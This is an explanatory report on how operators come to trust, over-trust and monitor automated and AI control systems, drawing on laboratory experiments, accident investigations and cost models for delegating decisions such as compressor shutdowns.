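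Milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70°C to 85°C counts as product. Cooler milk returns to the vat, while hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The participant always controls the heating by hand, but can set the pump's flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller. The score is the share of milk pasteurised successfully.

The experimenters gave the pump two types of fault. A control fault made it deliver a different flow from the one requested, and a display fault made the screen show the wrong flow. Each type could be absent, constant or randomly varying, which gave nine combinations. In the Tsukuba version, a constant fault added 10%. Participants rated their trust in the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line.

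Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. If the same held on a distillation column, a poor purity estimate would not reduce operators' trust in an independent interlock. The milk plant experiment does not show what happens to trust when one learned model both estimates purity and sets the valve.

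Trust also took time to change. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992), the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's review, Lee and Moray (1992) found that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and then partly recovered, even while the fault continued. The recovery can be reasonable, because people who have learned how a faulty pump behaves can allow for it.

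### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) found that people tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual skill, and manual control when the reverse was true. An operator whose trust in the column's AI stays at 70 out of 100 may therefore hand over the steam valve on a difficult night, when their confidence in their own skill falls below 70, and take it back on an easy night, when it rises above 70.

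John Lee's dissertation modelled how this choice changes from trial to trial. In simplified form,

$$u_t = a\,u_{t-1} + b\,(T_t - S_t) + c$$

where $u_t$ is the share of time in automatic control on trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust, $S_t$ is self-confidence and $c$ is the person's general bias for or against automation. The first term represents habit. Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4, and a fault moves trust from 20 points above self-confidence to 20 points below it. Automatic control then falls by 16 percentage points on the first trial and by about 26 on the second, and eventually settles 40 points lower. Someone who looked only at the first trial would underestimate the effect of the fault.

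The full model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence account for only part of this close fit. The model also includes past behaviour and individual bias, so it will predict well whenever people keep doing what they did before. In a further experiment, the model still described people's choices under different faults, and the biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation.

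### What the replications upheld

Jieun Lee ran the pasteuriser experiment twice, first with male students from various subjects and then with male and female engineering students.

| | Muir and Moray | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 12 (9 analysed) | 12 (10 analysed) |
| Faults that significantly lowered trust | Control and display | Display | Display |
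| Time in automatic control | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation between trust and automatic control | High | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Best predictor of trust over time | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability | Dependability, but faith at the end of training |

Both replications supported the finding that visible faults reduce trust. A randomly varying display lowered trust by 8 or 9 points out of 100, although it had no significant effect on the score. A constant control fault reduced the score by 4 to 6 points. It lowered average trust by a similar amount, but with so few participants this drop could be due to chance. Familiarity seemed to matter about as much as accuracy. In the first replication, trust rose by about 4 points over four runs when the pump responded exactly as commanded, and by about 3 when its response included random errors.

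The link between trust and use was much weaker than in the original study. A correlation of 0.31 means that trust accounts for about 10% of the variation in the use of automatic control, and a correlation of 0.09 means less than 1%. Most of the variation was between people. In the first replication, three of the nine people never used automatic control and three always used it. In the second, use on the fault-free plant averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 48.3 points. With ten people, those figures are possible only if three used automatic control all the time and seven never did.

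Comparing trust with self-confidence helped only a little in explaining when participants used automatic control. In the second replication, participants spent 31% of their time in automatic control when they trusted the pump more than themselves, and 25% when they trusted themselves more. The difference is in the same direction as Lee and Moray's, but participants worked by hand most of the time even when they trusted the pump more.

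The original account of how trust develops did worst when tested. Muir had expected people to trust a machine first because its actions were predictable, then because it seemed dependable, and finally out of faith that it would cope with new situations. Her experiment with Moray found the opposite order. Jieun Lee found neither order, and neither did Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) in the two experiments in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* But the two projects share researchers and some results, so they are not fully independent. In the first replication, answers about dependability and predictability were so closely correlated at two of the four time points that their effects were hard to separate.

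Nobody knows why automatic control was so much more popular in Tsukuba. The original participants could earn a bonus, and the researchers who ran the replications had to guess some of the plant's settings. Jieun Lee also suggests that people have become used to automation, and that a difficult first practice session may have undermined confidence in manual control.

### Early failures, easy mistakes and reputation

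Trust also depends on when a failure happens. Jieun Lee's review cites experiments in which early errors reduced both trust and later use. Engineers are most likely to be correcting an industrial AI during its first weeks, so operators may judge it by its worst period. But trust can recover. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) reports driving-simulator studies in which trust fell just after a problem and then continued to rise as the automation worked well.

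Mistakes on easy tasks especially damage trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported in 2006 that operators lose trust in automated aids that fail at something the operators can easily do themselves. This is a sensible way to judge a colleague, because someone who misreads a gauge will probably struggle with a difficult diagnosis. It works less well for a learned model, which may miss an obviously stuck valve and still predict the level better than any operator.

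A false alarm gives operators reason to doubt the next alarm, while a missed fault gives them reason to check the process themselves even when no alarm sounds. A single trust score can hide which of these has happened. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate offset the delay. What colleagues say in the control room can therefore change how much operators rely on a system, even when the system itself hasn't changed.

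A supplier's reputation can also create trust before operators have seen the product work. In one driving study that Jieun Lee cites, drivers given an introduction designed to promote trust paid less attention than other drivers. A vendor's presentation during operator training could have the same effect.

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found that trust influenced delegation more strongly when participants knew a machine was running the pump than when they were told another operator was. The same automatic controller ran it in both cases. Lee and See suggest one reason is that people may feel solely responsible for what automation does but share responsibility with a human colleague.

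### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can ask people about their trust in questionnaires or infer it from their behaviour. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, list behaviours that can indicate trust, including how often people agree with the system, how long they take to respond, whether they verify its output and how often they intervene. The relationship between trust and checking is fairly consistent, since Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation more when they trusted it less, and John Lee found the same.

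In the second Tsukuba replication, participants said they trusted the pump in 75 of 90 cases, but preferred its automatic controller in only 27. The questionnaire was about the pump, while the choice was between two ways of controlling it, so participants could believe that the pump worked and still want to run it themselves. If a plant owner asks operators whether they "trust the system", it could be similarly unclear whether their answers refer to the AI, the control system around it or the interlocks.

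Even checking can be a misleading measure of trust, since the procedure may require operators to keep checking an AI they trust. Neither kind of measure shows whether trust is justified until someone compares it with what the system can do.

Goroza and colleagues plan to make that comparison with a sorting game. Players will choose what share of the pieces to give to an automated partner that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of them, and will rate their trust in it at regular intervals. The best share also depends on the player's own ability, so a partner that can handle 80% of the pieces should not necessarily get 80% of the work.

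### Estimating the gap during work

Some researchers want software to detect misplaced trust as it happens. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how trustworthy the system is ($M$) and how much the user trusts it ($H$). The trust gap is $H - M$. If it exceeds a set threshold in either direction, the software warns the user and prompts the language model to respond differently.

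To estimate the machine's trustworthiness, $M$, an observer labels events as evidence for or against it. Suppose the combined evidence is 0.6 in favour, 0.2 against and 0.2 undecided. The software splits the undecided part equally, so $M$ is 0.7. The estimate of the user's trust gives about 85% of the weight to whether they adopt the system's answers and about 15% to their own ratings. If that estimate is 0.9, it exceeds $M$ by 0.2, which would count as over-trust under a threshold of 0.15.

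Ding and colleagues recorded 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and reliability in all six cases of over-trust where the system used them, although its policy was to respond with explanations. They also found two design faults. The machine's score started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the task, and thresholds meant to make the system react sooner in riskier situations did not. In a control room, operators' adoption of advice would be a poor guide to their trust whenever they were too busy to do anything but accept it.

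Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid estimating attitudes altogether. They measure poor calibration by what it costs:

$$T = \sum_t R(o_t^*, x_t) - \sum_t r(o_t, x_t)$$

The first sum is the reward from the best decision in each situation $x_t$, and the second is the reward the team obtained. If the best decisions would have saved 100 tonnes of steam and the team saved 80, poor calibration wasted 20 tonnes. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which choice works best in which conditions, then indicates whose opinion to follow in each case.

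Following these indications would have raised rewards by 10% to 38% on three sets of past decisions, but nobody tested whether people would follow them. The measure also requires knowing which decision would have been best, which is often impossible on a running column because only one valve position gets tried. And if both the AI and the operator suggest a bad move, the loss is little help in judging which of them deserved trust.

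*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, October 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that trust calibration suits problems with known options, outcomes and goals, but that researchers now apply it far beyond such problems. In the paper's example, an AI correctly tells a hiker which path is shorter. The hiker takes that path in a storm, finds no shelter, slips and is injured. Perfectly calibrated trust in the AI's distance estimate would not have helped, because distance was the wrong thing to consider.

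Benk and Sokol accept calibrating trust to reliability for the well-defined tasks the idea came from, and despite their paper's title, they do not say that trust is irrelevant. Holding a column's level between 45% and 55% is a well-defined task, but deciding during an unfamiliar upset whether to keep producing, run at reduced load or shut down may not be. An operator could be right to trust the AI's forecast of the level and still need colleagues' help to decide what the goal should be.

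### Confidence displays, explanations and practice with failures

Most evidence on how to match people's trust to a system's reliability comes from outside control rooms. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 publications that tested ways to do this. It found no field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) also reports that research on modern factories neglects workers' trust and autonomy.

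The simplest remedy is to show operators the AI's confidence. Henrique and Santos cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which a confidence figure for each case improved people's trust calibration but not their decisions. People may learn when to doubt an AI without having a better answer of their own. The display also helps only if the AI's confidence is accurate, which is least certain during a fault.

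Explanations can help or get in the way. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at catching and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much information. Senoner and colleagues found that explanations helped in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which workers at an electronics factory used an AI to make 9,600 assessments of whether products were defective. Those who also saw a heat map of where the AI had found signs of a defect performed 7.7 percentage points better than those who saw only its prediction.

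The heat map directed workers to a spot they could inspect. On a column, the nearest equivalent would be naming the two sensors behind a warning and showing their recent readings, rather than displaying the model's internal weights. An inspector can usually look at a circuit board again, but an operator may have to act before a second reading arrives.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants deal with upsets in the simulated control room of a formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload. The paper is inconsistent about whether they also improved situational awareness. The researchers report an improvement in the abstract, but warn in the introduction that awareness may fall and that people may rely on the system too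 much.

Abbas and colleagues also used logs of the process and of participants' actions to predict who would cope with an upset. Their predictions were right 95.8% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many participants coped. A plant owner might still learn more from such logs than from asking operators how much they trust the AI.

Warning people about a system's limits has mixed effects. Jieun Lee's review cites driving studies in which advance warnings lowered initial trust, but also one in which drivers given a detailed description still trusted the automation too much. Letting people experience failures looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people and a simulated process-control task. Participants who had seen their automated aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.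 If a plant's engineers trained the AI on a simulator, operators can use the same simulator to practise catching its mistakes.

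## What happens when operators over-trust a system that is nearly always right?

Operators can watch an AI fail several times in an afternoon on a simulator, but they may wait years to see it fail on the real column. If the AI fails 0.75 times a year, the highest rate consistent with four trouble-free years at Yokkaichi, and four crews share the shifts, each crew will see a failure about once every five years. Every shift without a failure gives them another reason to think the AI doesn't need watching.

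Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes justify. An operator who stops glancing at the column's level because the AI has held it steady for months may be complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without weighing the evidence oneself, as when an operator accepts the AI's diagnosis of a failed reflux pump even though the flow meter shows the pump running normally. Both can get worse over time, because operators who rarely intervene lose track of what the plant is doing and get out of practice at running it by hand.

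### How much checking is enough?

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the first experiment to measure how complacency harms performance. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand over four 30-minute sessions while an automatic monitor looked for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the monitor missed. For some participants, the monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

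After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than people whose monitor's reliability varied. Some of the constant monitors were consistently poor, which suggests that steady performance, as well as a good record, can lead people to stop checking. But when people only had to watch for malfunctions, they did it very well regardless of how the monitor behaved. The problem seems to arise when other work competes for attention, as it usually does in a control room.

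Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Checking a reliable system takes time from other tasks, so the best strategy may be to check it rarely, and an operator who does this will sometimes miss a failure. They argued that researchers should work out how often an ideal operator would check, and call people complacent only if they check less often than that.

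A simple model shows what such an optimum looks like. Suppose each check costs $c$, the AI fails $\lambda$ times an hour, and every hour that a failure goes unnoticed costs $h$. Checking every $T$ hours costs $c/T$ an hour. A failure starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so late detection costs about $\lambda h T/2$ an hour. The total is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

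Suppose a check takes one minute, the AI fails once in 1,000 hours, and each hour a failure goes unnoticed is as bad as losing 200 minutes of the operator's time. The best interval between checks is then about 3.2 hours. If the AI becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval grows only tenfold, to about 32 hours. At that interval, a failure would go unnoticed for 16 hours on average, even with an ideal operator. If the column can't tolerate that, the plant owner needs a separate alarm, because blaming operators for inattention won't help.

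The weakness of this rule is that it requires the failure rate $\lambda$, which nobody knows for an AI with a clean record. An operator who relies on personal experience may have seen no failures and so estimate the rate as zero. The best interval between checks is then infinite, so an operator can follow a sensible rule and never check the AI.

The optimum also depends on the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation with constant, high reliability strayed further from that optimum, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Moray and Inagaki's objection means that a plant owner can't judge operators' attention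 from missed failures alone, although those failures can still do harm.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

People can act on advice without looking any further. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, designed to resemble control-room work. The system kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An alarm then came on, and the participant had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

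The 56 participants were engineering students, split into four groups of 14. One group worked without help throughout. The others worked alone for one 40-minute block, with an automated aid for three blocks, and then alone again. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got the next one wrong. The researchers had told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

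| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Wrong diagnosis on the last fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (manual group) | Longest | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed the necessary actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and carried out the actions once approved | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

With the aid, people ordered the right repair first time for almost every ordinary fault, compared with 91% in the manual group. Even counting the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, each person with the aid made about 0.4 mistakes over the 19 faults, compared with about 1.7 in the manual group. But 18 of the 42 people with the aid made the same mistake on the same fault, whereas the manual group's mistakes were scattered across people and faults. If a plant owner runs the same AI on ten columns, ten crews could accept the same bad advice.

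Of the 18 people who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The people who caught it slowed down when the numbers didn't fit the diagnosis, while these 11 carried on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing".

The researchers tested the idea in a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a final, wrong diagnosis, and they asked what the participant had seen. Eleven people had accepted it, and six hadn't checked everything. Of the five who had, four couldn't correctly recall the evidence, and three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower than that. Only one person had noticed the contradiction and followed the advice anyway. Eleven people are too few to give reliable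 proportions, but the result weakens the idea that a record of which screens an operator opened shows whether the operator checked the AI.

Whether people had seen the aid fail mattered more than how long it had worked well. Nine of the 44 people who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. The first group did no worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. People who had seen an early failure gradually trusted the aid again but kept checking nearly everything.

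How often people follow bad advice varies widely. Two earlier experiments with the same kind of task found rates of 21% and 75%. Professionals follow bad advice too. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. The pilots did better with correct advice than with none, but worse with incorrect advice, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying the kind of icing.

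The way a system asks for approval may also change how carefully people check it. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, one aid carried out its plan unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Operators spent longer checking this aid than one that only gave recommendations, and coped better when it failed completely, even though the veto version ranks higher on the scale of automation levels. Clicking faster gained them nothing, so they could use the waiting time to check. In Manzey's experiment, by contrast, a quick approval ended the work sooner. Differences in time pressure and practice make the veto result hard to interpret, but it gives reason to doubt that an approval button always keeps a person more involved than a veto.

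### Advice from language models

Wrong advice from language models can mislead people in much the same way. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave doctors six written cases with a language model's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who saw correct recommendations. All the doctors had taken a course on AI, so general training was not enough to protect them.

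Half the recommendations in the first group were wrong, so the trial did not test a system that is nearly always right. It shows that doctors can follow a language model's mistakes, but it does not show how a year of good advice would affect their attention. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that the older findings may not carry over to generative AI. A chatbot can gather information, analyse it, choose a response and specify the action, all for untrained people and on any subject. Researchers established the classic effects with trained operators doing limited tasks, and nobody yet knows whether those effects will be stronger, weaker or different with generative AI.

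A control room is closer to the older experiments than to everyday chatbot use, because its operators are trained and a column is a limited system with instruments that operators can use to check the AI. The aids in Manzey's first experiment displayed a diagnosis and, in two of the three versions, a list of actions. But a language-model agent can also write a fluent explanation that refers to real sensors, and an operator who reads it may feel that the checking is already done.

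### The hardest cases with the least practice

The best-known argument about lost skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants. Bainbridge starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. On the column, the AI would handle ordinary changes in the feed, and the operator would take over when a sensor failed during a storm. Automating the easy part of the job makes the difficult part harder, because operators lose the practice that the easy part gave them.

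Hands-on skill suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the AI for two years may have become inexperienced again. If that person takes over the steam valve and the level starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the column is faulty or they are moving the valve too far. Correcting their own overshoots also adds work, usually when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge argues that an operator taking over in those conditions needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to provide the reverse.

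Knowledge of how the process works fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have had those skills. At Yokkaichi, operators had moved the two valves about every 15 minutes before the AI took over, so the AI's first years do not show how someone hired afterwards would manage.

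Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Besides learning the readings, they made predictions and decisions they could use later, such as expecting the level to rise when the feed changed at three o'clock. An operator who takes over from an AI after an alarm has to act without that preparation.

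Good automatic control can hide a fault until the operator has to take over. Suppose the column's heat exchanger is fouling. The AI opens the steam valve from 40% to 55%, then to 70%, and the level stays at 50% throughout. An operator who watches only the level won't notice a problem until the valve is fully open and the AI has nothing left to adjust. Bainbridge argues that the automatic system should also report unusual movements in what it controls.

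She also doubted that people could keep watch. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The students who opened the right screens but couldn't recall them confirmed this almost thirty years later.

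A more basic problem is that the operator is supervising a machine that makes better decisions. If a plant owner installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the operator can't check its reasoning in real time. Operators can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and they may not be able to tell a clever move from a mistake if they wouldn't have made either. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned to ask if they could stop the AI were in that position.

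The experimental evidence for loss of skill is weaker than the argument for it. During two hours with the most automated aid, one group in Manzey's experiment never had to carry out the actions themselves. Afterwards, they kept oxygen within range slightly less well than before, while the other two groups with aids improved with practice. They were no worse at diagnosing faults. Manzey and colleagues warn that an experiment lasting a few hours may understate a loss that develops over months or years.

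*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began using an AI that marks possible growths. In colonoscopies without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. But the doctors were still looking for growths every week with the AI's help, which is more practice than an operator gets who never adjusts a steam valve by hand.

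Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a reassessment with the same main title as her 1983 paper, still proposed research on the problems she had raised.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If these mechanisms are general, more automation should improve people's performance while it works and worsen it when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the main evidence, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

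The meta-analysis ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that ranking with how well people performed. A rank correlation of +1 means performance always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work, −0.34 for taking over by hand after the automation broke down, and −0.29 for situation awareness. Subjective workload also tended to fall as automation increased, although the individual experiments disagreed.

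The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. On the column, this would be the step from forecasting that the level will reach 60% to recommending that the operator open the valve to 46%. A plant owner would take that step while the AI was still in advisory mode, well before it controlled any equipment. The −0.90 figure is a good reason to test for the effect, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect's size, because only two of the six experiments measured how people took over and both came from Manzey's research group in Berlin.

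Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, so the results may not apply to professional operators. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with a computerised system at three levels of automation. With more automation, their situation awareness rose, contrary to the lumberjack effect's prediction, and they dealt with failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning think that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may never predict what happens in a real control room.

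Wickens and colleagues agree that realistic trials are badly needed, but dispute that this one tested the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that a relief valve in the simulated plant failed to close, while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. Automation that still works might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

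They also object to how the trial measured awareness. Crews had to say which readings were important at a given point, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The trial had no measure of routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight than the performance results.

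As Wickens and colleagues point out, the trial doesn't show how crews would cope if the automation itself failed. It is still useful evidence, because stuck valves and broken pumps are common, and the crews handled one such fault no worse with more automation. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports a similarly encouraging result from another complex control setting. As automation increased, workload fell in both normal and disrupted running, and people performed most consistently at the highest level of automation. But here too, a disruption to the process isn't necessarily a failure of the automation.

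The debate has since shifted to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation incidents to argue that a narrow definition leaves out events that matter. Failure would be just as hard to define on a column. If a level sensor sticks and the AI acts on the false reading, the sensor has failed but the AI has responded as trained. The operator sees the AI making bad moves for no apparent reason. Neither side's experiments cover this case well, though it may be one of the most common in practice.

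### A stuck gauge, a silent alarm and a loose cable

Official investigations of three well-known accidents describe people who relied on equipment that had stopped working but still looked normal. None of the equipment used a learned model.

At the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, a pipeline was filling a large tank with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. A gauge showed the tank's level in the control room and triggered the high-level alarms. If those failed, an independent switch was supposed to stop the flow. The official British report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), found that the gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. while the tank was still filling, so none of the alarms sounded. The independent switch didn't work either, because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The supplier hadn't made clear to the people who installed and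 maintained the switch that the padlock was essential.

Petrol began to overflow at about 5.37, and the vapour exploded at 6.01, injuring more than 40 people. The level reading had been flat for two and a half hours while fuel was still flowing in, which should have been impossible. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff hadn't always recorded it as a fault. They had learned to work around a gauge that usually started working again, and had no reason to think that the backup switch didn't work. The report doesn't attribute the accident to operator carelessness alone, because the operators had too little information about incoming fuel, one screen for many tanks, and a growing amount of fuel to handle.

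The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began with an alarm system that failed silently. FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, relied on software to alert its control room when a power line went out of service. According to the US–Canada task force that investigated the blackout, the software stopped working shortly after 2.14 p.m. Operators saw no new alarms, just as they would have if the grid had been running normally. Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major lines sagged into trees and shut down.

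Callers from neighbouring organisations also described trouble on the lines, but the operators discounted their reports because nothing on their screens matched. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice when the alarms stopped working. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but didn't tell the control room or make sure that the alarms were working again. The operators realised that something was wrong with the system at about 3.42, almost an hour and a half after the last valid alarm. The line whose loss set off the uncontrollable cascade shut down 24 minutes later. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line shut down could have prevented the wider blackout, which affected about 50 million people.

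The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had much longer to notice their error. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, and the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose less than an hour later. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm and showed small letters on its display to indicate the change. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the officers of several successive watches missed the letters, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket more than 33 hours after the cable came loose, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt.

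The officers checked the ship's position regularly, but they compared the receiver's output with a map display that used the same receiver, so the two always agreed. A separate radio-navigation system on the bridge would have shown the error. On the last evening, one officer didn't see a buoy that should have marked the ship's route, but told the captain that the ship had passed it. Lookouts later reported lights that didn't belong on that route. The investigators blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system, along with poor training and the design of the equipment. *On Your Watch*, an analysis of the same grounding, argues that automation creates new kinds of error rather than simply replacing human work, and that it delays both the consequences of those errors and the chance to correct them.

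In their accounts of AI control at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Ruwais, the companies describe no accident like these. They also say little about occasions when an operator nearly missed an AI's mistake, which would be the earliest sign of over-trust. In all three accidents, evidence that didn't depend on the failed equipment was available: fuel still flowing through a pipe, a voice on the telephone, a second navigation system. An AI can make such evidence harder to find. For example, Honeywell's system can replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. If that value were wrong and the operator's screen showed nothing else, the level could look as steady as it did at Buncefield.

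## How reliable must an AI be before a decision is delegated to it?

An AI that decides whether to stop a machine can stop it needlessly or miss a real fault. One mistake may be far more serious than the other, so operators need more than a single accuracy figure to judge whether the AI should make the decision.

Suppose an AI checks a gas compressor once an hour for signs of a failing bearing. A needless shutdown costs €200,000 in lost production, while a missed fault wrecks the compressor and costs €10 million. One missed fault therefore costs as much as 50 needless shutdowns.

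### Comparing the cost of mistakes

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected value of their decisions. Their method needs each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure. In a simplified form that counts only the extra cost of mistakes, the expected cost of one check is

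$$E = p\,m\,C_M + (1-p)\,f\,C_F$$

The expected cost of errors per decision is $E = p\,m\,C_M + (1-p)\,f\,C_F$, where $p$ is the probability that a fault is present, $m$ is the probability of missing a fault when there is one, and $C_M$ is the cost of a miss. If there is no fault, $f$ is the probability of a false alarm and $C_F$ is its cost. Engineers calculate $E$ with the AI's error rates and again with the operator's, and delegate the decision if the AI's figure is lower.

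The same costs determine how much evidence justifies a shutdown. If the current readings imply a fault probability of $q$, running on costs $q$ × €10 million on average, and stopping costs $(1-q)$ × €200,000. Stopping is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 10} \approx 2\%$$

An operator who waits until a fault is more likely than not will wait much too long.

Now suppose that one check in 1,000 coincides with a fault. The table compares an operator with two settings of the same AI. The sensitive setting raises an alarm on weaker evidence than the strict one.

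| Who decides | Faults missed | Healthy checks that end in a shutdown | Accuracy | Expected cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the compressor never stops | 100% | 0% | 99.90% | €10,000 |
| AI, sensitive setting | 1% | 1% | 99.00% | €2,100 |
| AI, strict setting | 5% | 0.1% | 99.90% | €700 |
| Operator | 10% | 0.05% | 99.94% | €1,100 |

The strict AI has the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as never stopping the compressor, but it costs about a fourteenth as much. The operator is the most accurate of the four options but costs more than the strict AI because the operator misses twice as many faults. If faults were rarer than about one in 5,000 checks, the operator would cost less than the strict AI.

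### When only 9% of alarms are real

Like the column's fault detector, which had the same error rates, the sensitive AI would raise about ten false alarms for every true one, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. That is enough for an automatic shutdown, because it is well above the 2% cut-off and stopping at every alarm costs much less than ignoring them all. But the AI would stop a healthy compressor about once every four days. CISA lists needless downtime and mistakes by distracted operators among the risks of AI alarm errors.

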